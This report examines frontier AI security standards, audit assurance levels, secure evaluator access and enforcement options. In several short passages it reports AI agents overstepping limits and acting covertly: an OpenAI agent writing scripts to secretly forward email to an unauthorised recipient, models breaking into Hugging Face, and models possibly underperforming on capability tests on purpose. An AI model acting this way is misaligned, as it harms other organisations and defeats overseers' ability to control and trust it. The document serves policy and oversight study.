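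Weights are files, so a company can encrypt them, restrict access to them and record who opens them. The assets row therefore shows a difference of degree, although a large one if a foreign state wants the files. Similarly, a developer can vet a dataset seller much as it would a software supplier, even if it can't find every poisoned answer. For end-of-life equipment, Cyber Security News recommends cryptographic erasure, certified destruction and cancelling leftover credentials, which work as well for weights as for payroll records.

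Learned behaviour is different because there may be no faulty line of code to find. In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times, the agent never ran them, and OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that training meant to help models resist prompt injection had caused the behaviour. Tighter isolation could have limited the damage if the agent had run the scripts, but it could not have revealed why the agent wrote them or stopped it from trying again.

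Companies already work around flaws they can't patch, such as design errors in processors, and some AI safeguards are workarounds of the same sort. But engineers can usually describe a processor's flaw precisely and test whether the workaround blocks it. With a model, they may know only that it misbehaved in a particular conversation. That makes a workaround harder to test, because a model that passes a thousand tests may still fail when someone words the request differently.

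General standards cover most of what a developer needs to protect a model from outsiders, but someone must still decide how strong the protection should be and fill the gaps inside accelerator networks. The standards are much weaker on harm that starts with the model. Developers need additional rules for that, either in a new document or in a new part of an existing one. NIST may take the second approach, as MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering splitting its updated incident guide into one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

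## Can formal standards be written and revised fast enough?

Standards writers have to finish the missing rules before the technology changes again, whether the rules go into a new document or an existing one. ISO, the IEC and the European standards bodies work by consensus, so a committee has to address objections from many countries before each new draft. Critics think this takes too long for frontier AI, because by the time a standard is published, it may describe attacks from several model generations ago.

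Defenders of formal standards reply that the slow process makes the result acceptable abroad. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, according to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025). Even a good document that a few engineers wrote in a year does not have the status of an international standard.

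### Four years of work on ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090, the guidance on security threats to AI systems, went through these stages:

- 2022: A working group started the project, according to ISO27001security. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.
- March 2024: ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft.
- April 2025: ISO/IEC (2025) issued a public draft of 46 pages. Voting on it closed on ISO/IEC's deadline of 10 July.
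- February 2026: The text had reached its final draft stage, as ISO27001security's *AI security standard at FDIS* reported. The edition from ISO/IEC (2026) is dated June.
- October 2026: ISO published the standard on the 14th.

Roberts and Ziosi put the normal time for an ISO standard at 18, 24 or 36 months, so 27090 took longer than usual. Some of the delay did little to build consensus. Publication came fifteen months after voting on the public draft closed. For nearly eight of those months the text was a final draft, which national bodies normally accept or reject without technical changes. Faster handling at that stage could have saved months without taking away anyone's chance to comment.

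When the project began, a typical AI product was a predictive model that sorted images or scored loan applicants. By the committee draft, chatbots were in everyday use. By the public draft, developers were selling agents that could browse the web and run code.

The committee had time to cover prompt injection and output injection in the standard, which affect both chatbots and agents. But the threats that ISO27001security lists do not include an agent acting against its own developer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face three months before the standard was published, when it was too late to change its substance.

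The scope had also narrowed, from "security threats and failures" in the committee draft to "security threats and compromises" in the published standard. The earlier wording would have suited agents better, because a model that does damage without any attacker has failed but has not obviously been compromised.

Revision may be slow too. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), although a committee can start sooner. On the usual schedule, 27090 would come up for revision in 2031.

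*AI security standard 27090*, a blog post from ISO27001security, calls ISO's process a "sausage machine" but also defends it. Its defence is that AI risks and controls change daily, so any committee would struggle to keep up, that ISO keeps improving a standard once it exists, and that the best standards stabilise markets and are widely accepted. This argument is good for subjects that change little between editions, such as access control, but weaker for attacks on agents.

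### Europe's late standards

Late standards have delayed the EU's AI Act, which sets broad duties and relies on harmonised standards for the detail. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the duties it covers. Companies may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show compliance another way.

Article 15 includes the Act's cybersecurity duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Its fifth paragraph requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, against poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

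In May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the final AI Act, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

The standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282 ("prEN" marks a draft European Standard). Work on it began in October 2024, according to *prEN 18282* (2026), a page from the German standards body DIN. That was 17 months after the Commission's request. The committee released a draft in May 2026, and DIN took comments until 15 July (DIN, 2026). In October, European Parliament Research described all the requested standards as still under development, except one on quality management.

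CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) will give frontier developers only limited help, even when it is finished. It covers threats specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. Only about one of its 12 pages on protective measures deals with generative AI. The drafters accept that some methods are still immature, so where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. The definition of data poisoning comes from the public draft of ISO's 27090, so ISO's work was useful to others before ISO published the final standard.

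Article 15 also applies only to high-risk systems, while the duties for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for that chapter. It refers developers to the Code of Practice, which cannot give them a presumption of conformity.

To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote on a draft AI standard if national bodies approve it at the public enquiry. The committee then deals with the comments in the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the decision as "exceptional and temporary". Skipping the vote saves time, but companies may adopt a standard before a mistake reported in the comments is corrected.

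EN 18286, the standard on quality management, was the first to complete the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October as the date its citation took effect, the same day that ISO published 27090. Companies that follow EN 18286 get a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains, but not with Article 15.

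EN 18286 took 41 months from request to citation, which is fast for a European standard. CEN-CENELEC puts the 2024 average at 6.1 years, including 1.2 years for the steps between publication and citation. Those steps involve little further consultation, and CEN-CENELEC and the Commission have been shortening them.

The law was still due to apply before the other standards were ready, so the EU changed the dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That was six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

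Duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) attributes the delay to missing standards and to member states that were slow to designate the authorities and assessment bodies the Act needs.

Some high-risk systems may never have to comply with the rules. Soares (2026) explains in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that a system on the market before the new date is exempt unless its provider significantly modifies it. Systems meant for public authorities have until the end of 2030 to comply. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 15, which gives it a reason to launch early.

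The European Commission has proposed reforms that would cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. That is still about as long as ISO/IEC 27090 took.

### Faster routes and what they give up

The table compares these two standards with four documents that took a year or less.

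| Document | Start and finish | Time | Who settles the text | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Specification, April 2025; European Standard, December 2025 | 8 months | ETSI, then national bodies | Voluntary, no presumption |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Executive order, October 2023; final text, July 2024 | 9 months | NIST | Voluntary guidance |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Act published, July 2024; final Code, July 2025 | 12 months | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | A way to show compliance, no presumption |
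| SL5 standard | Task force founded, March 2025; version 0.1, March 2026 | 12 months | The task force | None |
| EN 18286 | Request, May 2023; citation, October 2026 | 41 months | National bodies | Presumption for Article 17 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Project begun, 2022; published, October 2026 | About 4 years | National bodies | Voluntary guidance |

The times are only a rough guide because they are measured from different starting points. ETSI's eight months exclude the British government's earlier work on the same text. Counted from the start of the British consultation in May 2024, the standard took 19 months.

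ETSI gave up some international consultation. Most of the debate about the text took place in Britain, and national bodies elsewhere had three months to respond to wording that was nearly final. They still had a formal say, which the other three fast routes did not offer.

NIST can move quickly because it decides which public comments to accept and no other country has a vote. Three months after the Hugging Face breach, it published practices with the NSA and CISA for incidents involving AI agents. But its control overlays have fallen behind schedule.

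The EU Code has the strongest legal role of the four, but developers can decline to sign it. The SL5 Task Force gave up the most representation and legal standing. Its engineers know frontier data centres well, but customers, civil society and foreign governments have no vote on its text, and no law refers to the text.

ISO has faster procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation write a specification and submit it for approval. Roberts and Ziosi think these procedures are still slow compared with AI development and, because they involve less scrutiny, make it easier for companies to shape the result in their own favour. They are more hopeful about NIST's "zero drafts", early texts that NIST prepares with wide public input as a starting point for formal committees.

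The European Commission can in some cases write "common specifications" itself when standards are late. *Common Specifications*, by the Swedish trade board Kommerskollegium, warns that extending this option to more laws before the wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

These losses matter less if the formal process is not very balanced either. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Each country has one vote at ISO, but a multinational can place experts on several national committees. A slow process can also favour large companies, because they can afford to keep attending.

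Formal bodies do give outsiders rights that an industry group need not offer, though many outsiders can't afford to use them. The consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in how European bodies develop AI standards.

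### Is frontier practice settled enough to standardise?

Standards bodies work by consensus, so disagreement among experts about what a frontier standard should contain makes the speed problem worse. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 specialists in AI standards and concluded that experts do not agree on the newest problems. Their case study was fairness in large language models. Researchers have well-tested ways to reduce bias in a system that sorts job applications, but they agree much less on what fairness means for a model that writes text on any subject.

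They recommend that formal bodies handle "trailing-edge" issues, where practice is established, mostly through process and management standards. Industry groups and government AI safety institutes would write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" issues such as new testing methods. A standard with dimensions and performance requirements is enough for a shipping container, but for an advanced model, a formal standard might require testing before release while a group such as MLCommons, an engineering consortium, supplies and updates the benchmark.

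Fairness is unusually hard to standardise because countries disagree about what it means and have different discrimination laws. Much of security is easier, because engineers in every country can agree on whether a file is encrypted, and the access controls that protect model weights are well established. Capability thresholds are more like fairness, because they depend on how much danger people will accept and on tests that are still immature. The case against standardising too early is therefore much stronger for thresholds than for weight security.

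*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* also proposes several tracks, which it rates by responsiveness, legitimacy and technical expertise. The ratings are the paper's own judgements:

- A group of safety institutes and similar bodies from the 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly wealthy democracies, gets high marks for responsiveness and expertise but a low one for legitimacy. The paper suggests it for safety thresholds.
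- A group that includes the United States and China gets medium marks for responsiveness and legitimacy and a high one for expertise. It would suit standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents.
- The ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI gets a high mark for legitimacy and low ones for the other two. It would suit shared terminology and standards that help systems work together.

The first group could later submit its standards to ISO/IEC, so standards written quickly might gain wider acceptance over time. It is awkward for the track with the least legitimacy to set thresholds, because if a model helps someone start a pandemic, people in countries that had no say in the threshold will suffer too. But the slowest track might not produce a threshold until long after a model had crossed it.

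Supporters of early standards also argue against waiting because developers go on setting their own rules in the meantime. They can also cite Ziosi and colleagues, who found that developers' safety frameworks and ISO's risk standards already follow the same broad process. That process is probably settled enough to standardise now, and the INCITS project on frontier risk could do so without prescribing particular tests or thresholds.

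The division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi recommend carries a risk. If a formal standard requires developers to use the latest specification from an industry group, that group can change the real requirement at any time, and the national bodies will have approved little more than the outline. A committee could insist on approving each new version, but that would bring back much of the delay.

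## Can an outsider verify that a standard is met?

Customers and governments that rely on a standard need a way to tell whether a developer meets it. Supporters of outside checks point to audits of company accounts and inspections of aircraft, where independent examiners see confidential material and publish conclusions that others rely on. Sceptics reply that frontier developers change their models every few weeks and control nearly all the evidence, and that for some requirements there is no agreement on what counts as good evidence.

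Both sides can be right, because some requirements are much easier to check than others. Auditors have five main methods:

- Documents: policies, records and earlier test reports show what a company intended or claims to have done. They are cheap to read and easy to polish.
- Interviews: staff can explain whether anyone follows the documents, although they may be mistaken or coached.
- Configuration: the auditor reads the settings of running systems. This is strong evidence about those systems on that day.
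- Tests by hired attackers: a successful attack proves that a weakness exists. A failed one shows only that this team did not find a way in with the time it had.
- Continuous monitoring: software reports changes as they happen, provided that it covers the right systems and nobody has tampered with it.

The table applies these methods to three requirements.

| Method | Stored weights are encrypted | Training data is checked for tampering | A dangerous capability is below its threshold |
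|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Read the encryption policy and the list of stored copies | Read the record of each check and what staff did about the results | Read the test plan, the full results and the reasons for the threshold |
| Interviews | Ask engineers where they keep spare checkpoints | Ask who can skip a check before a deadline | Ask testers whether they had enough time |
| Configuration | Read the encryption setting for each copy | Confirm that unchecked data cannot enter a training run | Confirm that the tested model is the one in use |
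| Hired attackers | Try to read a copy without the key | Plant altered examples and see whether the checks find them | Try to make the model do the dangerous task |
| Monitoring | Send an alert when an unencrypted copy appears | Send an alert when a dataset changes after its check | Repeat the tests when the model or its tools change |

### What the evidence would settle

Encryption is the easiest of these to verify. Suppose a developer lists 400 stored copies of its weights. A script can check the encryption setting on all 400 in minutes, and a tester can confirm a few by trying to open them without the key. Checking only a sample would be much less reliable. If four copies were unencrypted and an auditor opened 40 at random, the auditor would have about a two-in-three chance of missing all four.

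It is harder to verify that the list is complete. A researcher may have saved a checkpoint to a disk that everyone has forgotten, and checking the 400 listed copies would not reveal it. Comparing the list with storage bills and training logs would help. The auditor also has to find out who holds the encryption keys, because a thief who has one can decrypt the copies it protects.

The requirement to check training data is more awkward because a developer can meet it and still train on poisoned data. Records can show that the checks took place but not that they work. In the earlier example, an intruder altered 300 of 200,000 answers. An auditor who read 1,000 answers at random would have a 22% chance of seeing none of the 300. Even if the sample included some, the auditor would have to tell them apart from ordinary bad code. A better test is to plant altered answers in a copy of the dataset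 and count how many the developer's checks catch. If they catch 80 out of 100, the auditor knows roughly how well the checks detect that kind of alteration, though a real attacker would probably choose a subtler one.

Even complete and honest test records can't fully establish whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose a model fails all 50 attempts at a difficult cyberattack. If each attempt is independent, a model with a 5% success rate would produce that result about 8% of the time. A criminal who ran that same model 20 times would have a 64% chance of at least one success. More attempts would reduce this uncertainty, but the testers might still have used the wrong tools, or the model might have underperformed on purpose.

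Standards are easier to audit when their wording is specific. If a rule requires encrypting every stored copy and keeping a list of the copies, an auditor can check both. ETSI's wording, "proportionate protections", leaves the auditor to decide what counts as proportionate.

### A checklist for auditors

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (June 2026) shows how to combine these methods when auditing companies that develop, train and distribute models. It gives a numbered list of things to check for each control in the alliance's AI matrix.

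For the control on secure development, the auditor interviews the people who lead model development, reads the policies and obtains an inventory of every model the company built or changed during the audit period. The auditor compares the inventory with training logs and deployment systems to check for missing models, then chooses a sample. For each model in the sample, the auditor looks for evidence that the company tested it against attacks, evaluated its privacy risks and assessed it for bias before release. The auditor also verifies that the company signs its weights and checkpoints and validates them before deployment.

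Comparing the inventory with the logs could catch a model omitted from the inventory by mistake. The check is weaker against a dishonest company, because the company also supplies the logs.

The guidelines also deal with certificates that cover only part of a company. The auditor collects any existing SOC 2 and ISO reports, then confirms that those audits covered training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure, so an ISO 42001 certificate limited to a chatbot would not be enough.

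For attacks through a model's inputs, auditors mostly review testing done by others. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that the developer regularly runs red-teaming exercises, to read the findings, and to look for improvements that followed. It sets no minimum result for these exercises, and auditors have to judge for themselves whether the exercises were hard enough.

### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

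Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious kind of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define it as a rigorous examination by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Academics who test a public chatbot are not conducting an audit in this sense, because they lack that access. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess models, so their employers could benefit if such audits become common.

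The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as a criminal using a model to carry out cyberattacks.
- Unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files.
- Information security, including theft of weights or customer data and sabotage of models.
- Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or its encouragement of self-harm.

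Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. The proposal leaves out broader effects on society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

The auditor should examine the whole company, because accurate findings about one part can still mislead. A developer's public chatbot might be well protected while staff use a more capable internal model with fewer safeguards. A model that passed its tests might become dangerous when the developer connects it to a new tool. Strong security around the public service doesn't help much if a thief can take the model's weights from the training cluster.

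Audits would come in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader can have in the audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An audit at a high level could therefore conclude that a developer's safeguards are poor.

The levels depend partly on how much access the auditor has to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests to the model and study the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model produces its answers, and white-box access includes the weights and all the internal calculations. The costs in the table are very rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

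| Level | Time | Typical access | What the auditor still assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to important systems, samples of training logs, internal safety documents and interviews across the company | The sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
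| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, hardware tests and short-notice inspections, with several independent teams | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

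An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the developer's list of its 400 encrypted copies of the weights, while an AAL-2 auditor would test some of the list against other records. At AAL-3, the auditor could search any system for copies the developer had left out. An AAL-4 audit would also have to consider that the developer might have hidden a copy and altered the logs.

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices in AI" because even the most thorough outside assessments they knew of in January 2026 did not go beyond that level. One of the first was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR examined Anthropic's methods, test results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards. In the most thorough pilots, evaluators saw some written reasoning, used versions of models without the usual refusals and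 received private statements from companies, but interviewed only one staff member in total.

The paper recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the most advanced developers. It predicted that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect their secrets.

### Why AAL-3 and AAL-4 are out of reach

At the upper levels, an auditor has to show that nothing important is missing, which is much harder than checking what the company provides. One possible method is compute accounting, which tracks how a company's chips are used. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the logs account for 70 million, the other 2 million could be idle time or an undisclosed training run. Better records would shrink the gap, but even a very small gap could hide a small fine-tuning run that removes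 a model's refusals.

Auditors also need to see information that developers have good reason to keep secret. Cryptography might help, because a zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. These proofs take too much computing power to be practical at the scale of frontier AI. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested software that lets each side keep its material private during an evaluation, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

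Finally, a conclusion at these levels has to stay true after the auditor reports it. Brundage and colleagues suggest devices that send a small, agreed amount of information out of a data centre and cannot carry commands back in. A simpler option is to embed auditors in the company with at least as much access as employees, as in US supervision of the largest banks and nuclear plants. Embedding needs no new technology, but an auditor who spends years among the same colleagues may become less willing to challenge them.

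Brundage and colleagues thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, though they marked both dates as uncertain. AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who believed that the company would take any chance to deceive its auditors.

### Tests of models and audits of security

Outsiders currently assess AI developers in two ways that are rarely combined. Specialists such as METR and Apollo Research test models, mainly for dangerous abilities and deception, which gives evidence about what someone could do with a model. Security firms and accountants examine a company's networks, accounts and procedures for evidence about who could get hold of the model.

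Model testing has grown quickly but remains patchy. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and pre-release tests by the institute and its American counterpart have found problems that developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues, surveying the field in January 2026, found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. The few with early access rarely got more than a few weeks, and sometimes got only days. Some lost time to strict limits on requests, or found that the developer had changed the model partway through testing, which invalidated their results.

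Developers usually choose whether to take part in outside evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic had regular relationships with outside evaluators, Google DeepMind used evaluators without naming them, and Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside tests of Chinese models before release. Confidential contracts often govern what evaluators may publish, so a reader may not know whether a short public summary left out a bad result.

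Security audits are more mature. Some leading developers hire outside firms for SOC 2 reports, ISO certification or simulated break-ins. Outsiders have done much less to assess the protection of model weights or other security problems specific to AI, and nobody appears to have published an independent assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. A customer could therefore see good model test results and a clean SOC 2 report from a developer and still not know whether a spy could copy the weights.

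Brundage and colleagues propose putting one lead auditor in charge of both kinds of work, even when different specialists do each. This would help with problems such as data poisoning, which each group might leave to the other.

### How to let auditors in safely

Each outsider with access to a model is another person a thief can bribe, impersonate or hack. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

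*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines this problem for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The project, which Google supported, drew on three workshops and 39 experts, including people from frontier developers. The paper covers independent evaluators of closed models but not government testers.

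Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert list seven security risks:

- theft of the model;
- theft of enough knowledge to rebuild it;
- manipulation of the model;
- bypassing of its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
- stolen login details;
- access that continues after the evaluation should have ended.

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to these risks. Permission to read a model's internals carries a high risk of theft. Permission to change them is the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor that affects everyone who uses the model later. Ordinary queries carry a medium risk of theft, through model extraction. The ratings are expert judgements, which they describe as indicative and open to revision.

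These differences are a reason to avoid both unlimited access and a total ban. An evaluator who only needs to measure a model's refusals can use ordinary queries. One who needs the weights can work in a secure environment that prevents copying, with login details that expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for most technical measures, while evaluators share responsibility for contracts, staff screening and secure storage. They also suggest assessing an evaluator's security before granting access.

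Hurel and colleagues want developers to review evaluators' queries for signs of theft, but a developer that can read the queries can also learn the test and train its model to pass. Brundage and colleagues instead want secure environments that stop the company from watching. A reasonable compromise would be to have a separate security team review the logs and forbid it from sharing them with the people who train the model. The auditor would then have to check that this separation works.

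The RUSI paper focuses on threats from people and mostly sets aside models that misbehave on their own. It came out in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach. Similar incidents have happened in other companies' test environments, so an evaluator has to contain the model as well as protect it from theft, and should probably meet the same isolation requirements as the developer.

### Who pays, how long results last and who does the work

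An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings from financial auditing. Under a common rule in that field, a client counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. That limit would be hard to meet in an industry as small as frontier AI, because even a firm with six clients paying equal fees would get about 17% of its fees from each.

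Insurers could pay for audits instead of the developer, since insurers lose money if an audit understates the risk. A regulator could also run a common fund, or the whole industry could pay a levy. There is little evidence about which would work best, and the paper recommends none of them, though it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Changing who pays wouldn't remove all the pressure on evaluators, because even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission to test the next model. Contracts would therefore have to protect access after an unfavourable report.

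Audit results can also go out of date quickly. An engineer could switch off encryption an hour after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things more often the faster they change. An auditor might examine governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor system settings continuously. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and would lapse when those conditions no longer held.

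It is sensible for an audit's conclusion to lapse after a big enough change to the system, but nobody has agreed on how big. If every update counted, a developer that made changes daily would almost never have a valid audit. But if only new models counted, the developer could give an old one access to email and payments without anyone reviewing it.

The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff. Many other qualified people own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding such shares directly and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

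Lead auditors could hire specialists for particular tasks, and academics could join after extra training. Brundage and colleagues think this would probably provide enough people for broad coverage at the lower levels, but not for AAL-3 or AAL-4 audits of every developer. If demand grows faster than the supply of competent auditors, some firms will sell quick, shallow audits. The paper therefore recommends public reports, at least quarterly, on how many audits the field can carry out and how good they are.

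## Should the standards be binding, and who would enforce them?

Under a voluntary standard, a developer whose auditor finds unencrypted copies of its model weights can fix the problem, leave the scheme or do nothing. If the standard is binding, a regulator or court can order the developer to encrypt them and fine it if it refuses. Most frontier AI standards are still voluntary, although the European Union and three American states now back some of the same duties with fines.

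### The case for voluntary standards

Developers have their own reasons to protect their models. The weights may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and customers may leave a company that cannot keep its weights safe. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) add in the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that many frontier developers have the money and expertise to secure their models without government help.

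Voluntary standards are also easier to change. If a law required one kind of encryption, developers would have to keep using it until legislators amended the law, even if a better method appeared. Updates can be slow. In the American programme that regulates chemical plants, an independent review found that the government had not revised the cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure once they have finished.

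Fixed compliance costs hurt small firms most. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million, but only 0.025% of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion. Many firms with fewer than 50 employees already report that security rules for contractors make it hard to enter the defence market. Strict rules in one country could also help competitors in another.

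The argument about small firms is weaker for frontier AI, because legislators can exempt small developers. The main duties in the American state laws, for example, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The argument about flexibility is stronger, since experts still disagree about capability thresholds and some security measures. But a law can require a result, such as keeping out a certain kind of attacker, and let the developer choose the method.

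### The case for binding rules

Suppose a security upgrade would cost a developer $300 million a year and cut the yearly chance of someone stealing its best model from 10% to 2%. A theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. The upgrade would save the company an average of $80 million a year, so the company would lose $220 million a year by paying for it. But it would save the company and the public together an average of $800 million a year, more than it costs.

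These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a company's failures mostly hurt outsiders. This problem is one reason the United States regulated security at chemical plants, since more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of one.

A large enough fine can change the company's decision. If the developer in the example thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught, the upgrade makes financial sense only if the fine is more than $440 million. A smaller fine might be enough if getting caught would also cost the company money through bad publicity or a halt to training.

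Competition makes the problem worse. A cautious developer that pays for the upgrade has $300 million less to spend on chips than a rival that doesn't. Anthropic cited this kind of pressure when it loosened its own commitments in February 2026. A binding rule makes the rival pay too, so managers who already want better security have less to lose by choosing it. The rule doesn't affect rivals outside the law's reach, but many foreign developers want to sell in Europe or the United States and would have to comply to do so.

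In 2025, Mitch and colleagues wrote that there was little precedent for a private AI developer's security failure causing significant harm to society. Supporters of regulation can now cite the later Hugging Face breach, in which a developer's failure harmed another company. The breach was far from a catastrophe, so people who doubt that frontier AI could cause one may still reasonably prefer lighter rules.

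### What RAND learned from other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States enforces security standards in other industries, including nuclear power, electricity, health care and payment cards. They count seven programmes, although their overview table lists eight. They also held 17 interviews, relatively few of them with current employees of AI developers. Too little public data exists to show which programmes produce the best security, so their conclusions are mostly about why companies comply.

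They identify four elements that a programme needs:

- **Leadership and capacity:** The body in charge needs legal authority, expertise and enough staff. The office that enforces HIPAA, the American law on health records, at one point had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or about one for every 17,000.
- **Security requirements:** Some programmes prescribe exact measures, while others set goals or adjust the rules to the risk. The chemical programme set 18 goals and let each plant decide how to meet them.
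- **Verification:** Somebody has to check. In the payment-card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses still received certificates.
- **Enforcement:** Programmes use fines, loss of a licence or contract, and bad publicity. Most let a company correct its faults first and save punishment for serious or repeated violations.

The electricity industry shows how a voluntary standard can become law. In 1965, a failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without power. The industry responded by forming a council, now called NERC, to write reliability standards. One careless utility could cause outages at neighbouring utilities, so every company had an interest in the others' compliance. But NERC could not enforce the standards, and some companies did not fully follow them.

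NERC itself eventually asked for legal powers. In 2005, two years after the largest blackout, Congress made the standards mandatory by law. The industry still writes them, and a federal commission approves and enforces them. A later government review found that the cybersecurity standards did not fully cover recognised best practice, so making them binding did not by itself make them strict.

Defence contracting is a better test of self-declaration. The Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) let contractors vouch for their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found missing multifactor authentication, poor handling of known vulnerabilities, and weak protection for sensitive information. The department then required many contractors to pass an outside assessment before they could win work. The contractors had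 fallen short even though the rules were already binding, which suggests that frontier developers would also need independent checks.

Binding programmes can also end. Congress let the legal authority for the chemical programme expire in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it.

### RAND's four options for frontier AI

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to govern the security of frontier developers. The ratings in the table are their judgements.

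| Option | Who would have to comply | Main means of enforcement | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | All developers of high-risk models | Fines, suspension of work and publicity | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
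| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Loss of certificate and publicity | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None | Low | Low | Low |

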